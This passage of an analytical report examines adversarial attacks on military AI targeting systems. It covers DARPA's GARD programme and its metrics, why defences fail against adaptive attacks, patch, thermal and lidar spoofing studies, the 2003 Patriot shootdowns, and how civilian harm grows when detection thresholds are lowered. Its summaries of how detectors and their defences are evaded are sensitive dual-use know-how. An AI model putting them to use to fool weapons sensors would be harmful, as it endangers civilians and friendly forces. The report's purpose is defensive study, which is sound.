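RAND and DARPA agree that laboratory papers are a poor guide to what would happen in a war. Their conclusions differ largely because they ask different questions. Zhang and colleagues at RAND ask which method an opponent with limited resources would choose, and expect it to be simpler than a computed pattern. DARPA wants to find out how a system can fail before the armed forces depend on it. Even an unlikely attack matters to a buyer of thousands of identical drones, because a pattern that works against one should work against the others.

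RAND and DARPA disagree about attacks that begin with a computer intrusion. Zhang and colleagues left these out of the RAND study, partly because an opponent inside the network could do something more destructive than alter pixels. Bastian, at DARPA, considers the combination of intrusion and computed patterns a major gap in earlier work. DARPA has the better argument, because shutting down a fleet of drones reveals the break-in, while an intruder who quietly copies the model's weights can use them later to design a pattern, at least until the model is retrained.

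How much an attacker gains by stealing a model's weights depends heavily on the attack. The gain was small in RAND's test, but the simulated radar scatterers and the older method of colouring 3D objects were far less effective against models whose weights the attacker didn't have.

SABER's score includes cost, but it will not answer RAND's question about cheaper methods because the programme excludes jamming a drone's radio link or hacking its controls unless the attack works through the AI. To find out what an opponent would choose, the organisers would have to run conventional attacks against the same drone and score them in the same way.

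Neither project measures how often an attack would make a weapon strike the wrong object. RAND studied only missed targets, and SABER's main measure for the drone is the mission failure rate. A drone that attacks a bus and one that flies home without firing would both count as failures, unless the organisers record them separately.

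## DARPA's GARD programme and the defences against adversarial inputs

Before DARPA hired a red team for SABER, it ran the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which paid universities and companies from 2019 to 2024 to protect learned models. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explained that existing defences stopped the attacks their designers had in mind but failed against others. GARD was supposed to produce defences that worked against whole classes of attack.

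### Goals and how DARPA scored them

In its 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked bidders for a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defence algorithms, and a testbed with realistic scenarios. The work would take 48 months. The teams would first protect single sensors, then several sensors of the same kind, and finally mixtures such as video with sound.

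DARPA ruled out military systems and military datasets because GARD was basic research. The programme's published tests therefore use street scenes, civilian overhead images and recorded speech, and provide little direct evidence of how well the defences would work on thermal images of a tank.

The main measure of a defence was

D = (M − P) / (N − P)

- N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence.
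- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

D is 1 if the defence restores everything lost to the attack, and 0 if it restores nothing. DARPA wanted a D above 0.3 in the first phase and above 0.95 in the last. If an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 20%, a defence with a D of 0.95 brings it back to 77%.

A second measure was the ratio of the accuracy restored by the new defence to that restored by an existing one. For sound and video, the final target was a ratio of 100. A defence can't normally restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so a new defence could meet this target only if the existing one restored about 1% of the loss or less. If the existing defence restored half the loss, a perfect new one would score 2.

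### Test scenes, tools and baseline results

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that the GARD teams had released their tools to the public. These included Armory, a testbed that runs attacks against defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences; and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences that its researchers knew to be broken, so that others could practise finding the faults.

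Armory's *Scenarios* describes tests with street views, overhead views, pedestrians in video, speech, and satellite data that combine radar with optical images. In many of the image tests, software fills a green rectangle in the scene with a patch adjusted for the light and the viewing angle. *Scenarios* calls these attacks "physical-like". According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), GARD's seventh evaluation used only patches inserted this way. The solicitation had called for at least one physical evaluation per phase. Among the scenarios Armory documents, the APRICOT photographs come closest to one.

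Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The defence was JPEG compression, which is meant to remove the attack by discarding fine detail. The table shows mean average precision on 20 images per test.

| Scene and sensors | Attack | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead, colour | Robust DPatch | 65% | 43% | 40% |
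| Overhead, colour | Adversarial Patch | 65% | 5% | not available |
| Overhead, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 66% | 59% | 61% |
| Overhead, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 66% | 14% | 16% |
| Street, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| Street, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 90% | 50% | 57% |

The choice of attack affects these results more than the defence does. In the street scenes, compression scores a D of 0.89 against Robust DPatch, just short of DARPA's target for the final phase. Against the stronger attack, the same defence scores 0.18 on the same images. In the overhead scenes it scores 0.04. A team that tested only Robust DPatch could have reported that compression worked.

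Compression also lowers accuracy on images that have not been attacked. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)*, which uses real overhead images, compression lowered the detector's precision on clean images from 28% to 23%, and under attack it restored at most about two percentage points. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, a targeted attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without compression.

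The GARD teams were supposed to beat these baselines. DARPA does not appear to have published how its best defences scored against the programme's numerical goals.

Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. HEART, a toolkit within the Pentagon's shared infrastructure for testing AI, includes part of ART.

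Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, was more guarded than Turek. In *Episode 6* of an Open Source Initiative podcast, he said that he didn't think one defence could stay perfect forever, and that a more robust system gives up a little accuracy. He also said practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can estimate how much security a longer key adds, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a defended model.

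### How adaptive attacks broke earlier defences

One cell in the table is empty because the stronger attack needs a gradient, which cannot be calculated through Armory's version of JPEG compression because it is not fully differentiable. This kind of obstacle can make a defence look much better than it is.

Defensive distillation, the classic case, trains a second network on a first network's output probabilities in a way that makes the second extremely confident. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat its inventors' claim that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

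The linear classifier from the start of the report shows what goes wrong. If all its scores are multiplied by 70, the image that scored +1 now scores +70. The probability of "target" is then so close to 100% that its slope is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, which a computer may round to zero, leaving an attacker who follows that slope with no direction. But the score still crosses zero at the same place, so changing each pixel by just over 0.01 still flips the label, and the attacker can use the slope of the score instead. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did essentially this in 2017, and their attacks succeeded every time on distilled networks.

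An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it to defeat a particular defence. If the defence compresses images before passing them to the model, for example, the attacker can run the real compression to get the model's output, then calculate the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

Athalye, the turtle's co-designer, used this method with Carlini and Wagner in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven depended on hiding the gradient, and the team defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially. Since then, withstanding a standard attack has, on its own, been weak evidence that a defence works. An opponent who captures a drone can study its defences as well as its detector.

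### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the gradient intact and tries to move the point at which the label flips. Engineers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answer for each attacked image. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

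- f_θ is the model with weights θ, x an image and y its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change, which can move no pixel by more than ε.
- L is the loss, and E the average over the training images.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the training software takes a batch of images, runs an attack of perhaps ten small steps on each, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without them.

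For the linear classifier, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly, because the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.02 × 100 = 2. Training therefore treats the image that scores +1 as a mistake that scored −1. It can correct the mistake by raising the score or by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights. Shrinking the sum stops the model from relying on thousands of faint cues at once.

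Madry's best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs that RAND also used, labelled 87% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 46% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels out of 255. Seven years later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% under attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). That is real progress, but the images are only 32 pixels square and the model still mislabels about a quarter of them under attack.

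The more serious limitation for weapons, which DARPA named in its solicitation, is that the protection covers only the kind of change used in training. A patch can change a mid-grey pixel by 0.5, or 25 times the ε of 0.02 in the example. Peng's radar networks likewise barely improved against simulated reflectors after training on pixel attacks. Engineers can train on patches or reflectors instead, as they can retrain on painted trucks, but they have to guess roughly what the opponent will build.

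### Finding a patch and cutting it out

Some defences try to locate the patch and remove it before the detector sees the image. One method, PAD, paints the suspected area black. Another, NAPGuard, is a detector trained to put boxes around patches.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested both defences against new patches for street scenes. Both performed well on the pedestrian photographs used for training. On high-resolution images from other collections, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small piece of it, and sometimes blacked out a building behind a pedestrian instead. The attack succeeded about as often with PAD as without it, or more often. NAPGuard's average precision at finding patches fell by half, and by 80% when its boxes had to fit the patches more closely.

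The defence was meant to handle unfamiliar inputs, but it failed on them. A military user should expect the same failure if the developers tuned the defence on city pedestrians and the drone flies over fields.

Even when a defence finds the patch, the detector may still miss the object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images, and concluded that the accuracy of patch detection is a poor guide to how well a defence works. One reason is that when the software blacks out a patch on a truck's roof, it leaves a black rectangle on the truck. In Woo and Lee's edited images, covering the roof with a random pattern was enough to lower the detector's precision by 36 points.

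### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) does this for image classifiers and a single patch of limited size:

1. The program makes many copies of the image and covers a different part of each with a blank mask. It chooses the positions so that at least one mask would completely cover the patch, wherever it is.
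2. It classifies every copy. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer.
3. If some copies disagree with the majority, it takes each dissenting copy and tries a second mask in every position. If the dissenting label survives all the second masks, that label is the answer.
4. If no dissenting label survives, the majority label is the answer.

If the classifier would label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the answer, even if the attacker knows every detail of the method. A copy whose first mask covers the patch keeps the right label whichever second mask is added. A copy that gets a wrong label must still contain some of the patch, and one of the second masks will cover it and restore the right label, so step 3 rejects the wrong one.

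On ImageNet, the defended classifier labelled 84% of clean images correctly, and the guarantee held for 62% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. For the other 38%, an attack might or might not work. The check is also slow because 36 mask positions give 630 different pairs, which is a lot of work for the processor on a cheap drone.

This certificate does not cover two separate patches, camouflage over a whole vehicle, or a larger patch. It also assumes that enough of the object remains visible once the masks are in place. If a truck is 30 pixels long and the patch fills most of its roof, a mask large enough to cover the patch also hides much of the truck. The proof applies to a classifier, which labels the whole picture, and does not carry over directly to a detector, which has to find each object first. The same group's *ObjectSeeker* (2022) handles some hiding attacks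 on detectors by running the detector on many partly masked images and merging the boxes.

### Refusing to label the unfamiliar

The system can also decline to give a label when an input looks too different from its training data. One simple test takes the numbers that the model computes internally for an object, called features, and measures how far they are from those of ordinary trucks:

d² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

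Here zᵢ is a feature of the new object, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the trucks in the training data. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, ordinary trucks average a d² of 100, and 95% of them stay below about 124. If zebra paint shifts every feature by half a standard deviation, which is too little to make any single feature look odd, the average rises to 125, and the system would refuse roughly half of the painted trucks.

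This can catch accidents and amateur paintwork. It is much weaker against an attacker who computes the pattern, because they can add d² to the quantity that the program minimises and search for a pattern that both causes the error and looks ordinary. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and got past all of them. DARPA excluded projects that only detected attacks, reasoning that detection alone does not solve the problem.

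The weapon's response to a refusal matters as much as the test. If it holds fire, a bus disguised as a truck is safer, but a truck crew can also protect itself by triggering a refusal. When a hiding attack stops the detector from drawing a box around the truck, the system has no object to test unless it also examines parts of the image where it has found nothing.

### Why ten frames are not ten chances

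A weapon's sensor records many frames of its target, which should make the weapon harder to fool. If a pattern hid a vehicle in 80% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of the vehicle staying hidden through ten frames would be only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

But consecutive frames are almost identical. At 30 frames per second, ten frames take a third of a second. A drone attacking at 200 km/h moves about 19 m in that time, so if it starts 500 m away, the pattern grows by only 4% in the image. The viewing angle, the sunlight and the dirt on the roof hardly change.

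If a vehicle hidden in one frame instead has a 98% chance of being hidden in the next, and the overall share is still 80%, the probability of it staying hidden through ten frames is 0.8 × 0.98⁹, or 67%. If the pattern works perfectly from four fifths of all directions and never from the rest, and the drone views the vehicle from only one direction, the probability is 80% however many frames it records. More frames improve the chance of detection if they come from a different direction or distance, or from another drone.

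The result also depends on how the software combines the frames. A common method adds up evidence as log-odds. Suppose a detector finds ordinary trucks in 90% of frames and raises a false alarm over empty ground in 5%. Each detection then adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9 to the log-odds of a truck, and each miss subtracts ln(0.95/0.10) = 2.3. If the pattern leaves two detections in ten frames, the total is −12. A system that began with even odds would then calculate odds of about 200,000 to one against a truck, even though two detections are four times what empty ground would normally produce.

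The error comes from assuming that every truck is an ordinary one. If the designers also allow for trucks that the detector finds in only 20% of frames, the same two detections make such a truck about four times as likely as empty ground. If frames were independent, acting on any single detection in ten frames would catch 89% of the disguised trucks but also raise an alarm over 40% of empty patches of ground.

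GARD tested trackers on simulated video of pedestrians, with the same adversarial pattern in every frame. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, the attack reduced the overall tracking score from 0.55 to 0.32. The tracker received far fewer detections but could still link them between frames, as the detection part of the score fell from 0.49 to 0.18 and the linking part only from 0.62 to 0.57. Under the weaker attack, video compression lowered the overall score further, from 0.48 to 0.34. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, which follows one person at a time, the average overlap between the tracker's box and the person fell from 0.55 to 0.14, and video compression raised it only to 0.19.

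### Several sensors

How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. In the invented example below, one pattern hides trucks from the colour camera 80% of the time, and another makes it label buses as trucks 80% of the time. The thermal camera, which neither pattern affects, finds 90% of trucks and mislabels 2% of buses.

| The weapon acts when | Disguised truck found | Disguised bus accepted as a truck |
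|---|---|---|
| The colour camera reports a truck | 20% | 80% |
| Both cameras report a truck | 18% | 1.6% |
| Either camera reports a truck | 92% | 80.4% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects the bus but helps the truck crew, who then have to defeat only one sensor. Accepting a report from either sensor forces the crew to defeat both but puts the bus at greater risk. No fixed rule solves both problems, though a system can search using reports from either sensor and attack only when both agree.

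Many systems instead feed all the sensor data into one network, which learns how much to rely on each sensor. The precision of GARD's overhead detector, which used colour and depth, fell from 66% to 14% when the attack could also alter the depth readings by up to 3 m. In a second set of 15 images, the limit was 3 cm, which should have left the depth data almost intact, but precision still fell from 58% to 19%. The network seems to have relied on colour even when depth would have been more reliable.

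An attacker can also target two sensors at once. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues designed one patch for both visible and thermal cameras. Thermal cameras don't detect colour, so the team's program searched for a shape that would show up on both. The patch defeated the visible and thermal versions of two detectors in 73% and 69% of cases, and the team confirmed the effect with real cameras at several angles and distances. The targets were people, as in all five attacks on thermal cameras in the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. A truck is harder to disguise this way because its engine, exhaust and tyres heat up as it drives.

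Paint has little effect on the shapes that lidar records, but an attacker can send the sensor false laser reflections. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used such reflections to make obstacles disappear from lidar data. Lidar systems commonly discard reflections that seem to come from very close, so a false near reflection can displace the real one and then be discarded itself. In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time, with success defined as removing 90% of the obstacle's points. The attacker has to keep a laser on the sensor, which is plausible beside a road but much harder against a munition diving at 55 m/s.

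An object can mislead a camera and a lidar at the same time without a transmitter. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues computed the shape of an obstacle that driving software overlooked in both data streams. The attack succeeded in over 90% of cases in digital tests on recorded road scenes. The team then 3D-printed objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar, and the effect survived. The tests assumed a white-box attacker with access to the fusion software, which was openly available. No comparable physical test on a weapon's combined sensors seems to be public.

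### The operator as a check

A garish square on the roof of a bus does not fool an operator and may make them suspicious. To deceive the software without alerting the operator, an attacker therefore needs a pattern that people don't notice.

In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO tested such a pattern on recorded video of nine land vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup and an SUV (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). They laid one faint pattern over every frame, as an intruder with access to the camera or its data link could, and put nothing on the vehicles themselves. They had the weights of the YOLOv3 detector they attacked.

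No pixel changed by more than eight grey levels. The team computed the pattern on two of the vehicles and tested it on the other seven, at distances from 1 to 4.5 km.

| Camera | Average precision without the pattern | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 62% | 2% |
| Thermal, night | 63% | 8% |
| Visible, day | 70% | 19% |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect in a related daytime test with the thermal camera. At half the strength, the computed pattern was less visible but still lowered the detector's score from 59% to 39%.

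A pattern made for one camera worked badly on another. The visible-light pattern reduced precision by only 7% on daytime thermal video and 2% at night. Each camera had its own detector, so the weaker effect could be due to the change of sensor, the change of model, or both. An intruder would still have needed a separate pattern for each camera, and access to each data stream.

Van Lier and colleagues judged by eye how visible the pattern was and did not test operators. They think trained operators might notice the subtle change. The pattern also adds fine texture that camera optics would normally blur, which makes compressed files larger, and software could check for this. Because the attack hides every object from the detector, an operator who sees vehicles on the screen without boxes around them has good reason to be suspicious.

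That requires an operator who has time to think and is not busy with several other drones. A Hornet's final approach lasts nine seconds. An operator who needs three seconds to notice a strange pattern and three more to decide has only three left to abort the attack.

Operators also tend to trust a system that is usually right, as Patriot crews did in 2003, with fatal results. The operator's judgement is then not independent of the system's, which is the same problem as with consecutive frames. Suppose an operator who sees the picture without the label would catch 90% of the disguised buses that the system labels "truck". One in ten would get through. If the operator sees the label and accepts it without checking the picture in half of the cases, five or six in ten would get through.

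## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the route from a wrong label to friendly fire or civilian deaths

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, labels them, and fires interceptor missiles at threats. Its crews trusted it too much during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. No adversary caused either error, and the labels came from criteria that people had programmed into the computer, not from a learned model. The cases are still useful because official inquiries traced, step by step, how a wrong label led to a strike.

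### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the pilot began his descent, the crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The crew queried the object's IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder, which answers with a code if the aircraft is friendly. They got no answer and fired. The interceptor killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

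The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. One was that the Patriot's criteria for labelling a target an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

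Without an IFF reply, the battery lost its main safeguard against a wrong label. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and it ruled out external damage. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the wrong label and the launch. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

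The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. They also had little other information, because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon chose its own targets.

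US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and that nobody had been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot. There are two accounts of how it happened.

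The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary does not explain how anyone could mistake a jet's radar profile for that of a much faster missile.

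Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for decades and took part in the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and that the operators were not looking at the F/A-18. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker, and found the jet instead.

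Hawley also explains how the launch happened. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, an officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare the launchers, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available one fired.

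The Army's investigators wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the engagement, which Hawley considered unfair. Central Command said it would discipline no one.

Hawley's version seems more convincing because it accounts for the missile-like track. But he wrote it more than a decade later, and part of it is his inference about what the crew knew. In either version, agreement between the operators added less evidence than it seemed to. A second battery's report is strong confirmation if the two observations are independent, but it adds little if both batteries see the same interference or if the second crew expects a missile because the first has reported one.

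### Two errors among 41,000 flights

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory committee, reports that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at some point. The committee also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

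When enemies are rare, a weapon that almost never misidentifies friendly aircraft can still make a large share of its attacks on them. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one per 20,500, but those two shootdowns were 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements. Reducing that share to 1% with the same traffic would have required an error rate of about one per 450,000 flights.

The committee recommended more operator control. The Army added checks and taught trainees to question the system's labels, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software. He doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, because they have to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then understand a complicated situation within a minute.

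Newer equipment has not removed the problem. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly Super Hornets over the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found recurring IFF faults and outages in Link 16, the network that connects ships and aircraft. The crew wrongly believed both were working and all friendly aircraft had landed. The two men in the first jet ejected, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

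Civilians have died in comparable failures. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

### Making friends or civilians look hostile

Each of these incidents began with a wrong label, and a targeted attack could cause the same kind of error, just as the colouring on the 3D-printed turtle made a classifier label it a rifle. A working transponder on the Tornado would have overridden the wrong label. An ordinary bus has no military transponder, so if a weapon without an operator labels it a military truck, there may be nothing to correct the mistake.

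However, getting a pattern onto the victim's vehicle is hard. Someone who can reach an enemy's trucks unnoticed could attach a bomb or a tracking device instead, which would be simpler and would not depend on the weapon's model. An attacker could more easily put the pattern on its own civilians' vehicles, but the only obvious gain is propaganda.

A transmitted signal avoids the problem of access. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, unintended interference was enough to create a false target on the screen, and the interceptor hit a real aircraft nearby. An opponent would have to produce a similar effect on purpose, at the right place and time, which is much harder than having it happen once by accident among thousands of flights.

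People could also die as a side effect of an attack. An army might lay out patterns that a drone labels as tanks, so that the enemy wastes munitions on them. A strike on a pattern beside a busy road could kill passers-by. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik proposes that legal responsibility moves to whoever made the countermeasure when the harm was foreseeable.

A false input can also lead to civilian deaths without anyone labeling a civilian as a soldier, if it causes a system to underestimate the chance that civilians are present. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a report on data problems in autonomous systems for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports a very low chance of civilians in an area because of spoofing or bad data. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*,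 he says soldiers who act on that report would not necessarily know it was faulty and might have no time to check.

### Letting an enemy through

A hiding attack harms the people the weapon was meant to protect. Suppose a city's defences normally stop 95% of attacking drones, so two out of 40 get through. If a pattern or coating reduces that rate to 80%, the defences still stop most of the drones, but eight get through instead of two.

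Popular Science describes a hypothetical robot that clears explosives from a street but overlooks a bomb because somebody has stuck a label on it that reads "soccer ball". The error would endanger anyone who then used the street. The idea comes from an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" made a recognition model mistake an apple for an iPod.

Fear of such misses affects how people design and operate weapons. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. The broad criteria and the training to shoot early served to prevent such misses, but they also contributed to the loss of the Tornado. If an opponent starts to hide its missiles or trucks, the defender has a reason to broaden the criteria further.

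### When the defender overreacts

Suppose a drone watches a road used by 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its detector flags 90% of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 1% of the civilian ones. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian is

F·C / (F·C + D·M)

- C is the number of civilian vehicles, here 980, and M the number of military ones, here 20.
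- F is the false-alarm rate, the share of civilian vehicles that the detector flags.
- D is the share of military vehicles that it flags.

The detector flags 18 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so about 35% of its flags are wrong. The false-alarm rate is only 1%, but there are 49 civilian vehicles for every military one.

The enemy now paints its trucks, so the detector misses more of them. The defender lowers the confidence threshold until the detector flags 90% again, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5%. The detector then flags 18 military and 49 civilian vehicles, so about 73% of its flags are wrong. Lowering the threshold caused the additional false alarms, since the paint did not make any civilian vehicle look more military.

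The more effective the paint, the further the threshold has to fall. If the scores of civilian and military vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% corresponds to fairly weak paint, with which the old threshold would still have caught 14 or 15 of the 20 trucks. If the paint were strong enough that the old threshold caught only six, restoring 90% detection would require a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

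| Situation | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| Weak paint, old threshold | 15 | 10 | 40% |
| Weak paint, lower threshold | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Strong paint, old threshold | 6 | 10 | 62% |
| Strong paint, lower threshold | 18 | 295 | 94% |

Leaving the threshold alone does not fully protect civilians, because the paint protects trucks partly by diverting munitions to other vehicles. With strong paint and the old threshold, the detector flags the same ten civilian vehicles but fewer trucks, so most of the vehicles it flags are now civilian. If ten munitions each attack one flagged vehicle at random, an average of 3.5 hit civilian vehicles when the trucks are unpainted, and 6.2 when the paint is strong.

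The mix of traffic matters as much as the detector. If half of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, about 1% of the flagged vehicles are civilian at the original settings, and about 5% at the lower threshold. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine's mid-range strikes have destroyed trucks on roads shared by civilian and military vehicles, but it gives no proportions, so it is unclear which of these calculations is closer to the real situation.

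A human check helps, but less than before. Suppose an operator approves 95% of the military vehicles that the detector flags and wrongly approves 10% of the civilian ones. Civilian vehicles make up about 5% of the approved targets before the paint appears, and 22% after the defender lowers the threshold. The operator also has 67 flags to review instead of 28. With an hour to review them all, the time for each drops from about two minutes to less than one, and the operator will probably wrongly approve more than 10% of the civilian vehicles.

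The defender can retrain the detector on painted trucks instead of lowering the threshold. But Branka Marijan warned in a France 24 report, which Modern Ghana reposted, that a system trained too aggressively might flag a civilian vehicle's logo "or something printed on a building".

Suppose that 30 of the 980 civilian vehicles carry bold black-and-white designs. The retrained detector again finds 90% of the military vehicles, but it also flags half of those 30 and 1% of the other civilian vehicles. About 58% of the vehicles it flags are then civilian. That is better than lowering the threshold, but the errors are now concentrated on vehicles with bold designs. A delivery van with a striped logo could be falsely flagged every time it passed a drone running that software.

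Disguise puts the defender under similar pressure. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*, reports a claim by Atesh, a partisan movement opposed to Russia, that Russian forces increasingly disguise military vehicles as civilian ones. This is ordinary camouflage rather than an adversarial input. The claim comes from one side, but if it is true, a detector that relies on appearance can keep finding those vehicles only if it also flags vehicles that look civilian.

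A defender could instead accept that it will miss more trucks, look for better evidence, or restrict attacks to roads with little civilian traffic. To keep civilians at 10% of the flags in the first example while still finding 18 trucks, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, one-fifth of the original rate. No published figures show how Ukraine or any other user has adjusted its detectors in response to paint.

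### The record of documented harm

There appears to be no public case of an adversarial input causing a death. The closest incidents involve AI in weapons or targeting, but no reported attempt to deceive it.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that the drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded, and that this could be the first reported case in the war of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, is more definite and calls it one of the first confirmed cases of lethal force guided by AI without real-time human oversight. Neither mentions a pattern or signal that misled the drone. The deaths may not have resulted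 from a wrong label, since the drone seems to have crashed on its way to the object it had selected.

In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the official who described the tyres on Russian bombers, said that machine-learning software had helped to identify the targets, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Iraqi government said that the strikes had hit civilian sites. Again, there is no suggestion that anyone had fooled the software.

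This absence is some evidence that adversarial inputs have not yet killed people often, particularly in ways that leave an obvious trace. It also fits Bastian's statement that, as of March 2025, nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. But weapons that select targets with a learned model have been widely used only for a short time, so there have been few opportunities for such a death, and the record is weak evidence of how dangerous the attacks would be if armies used them routinely.

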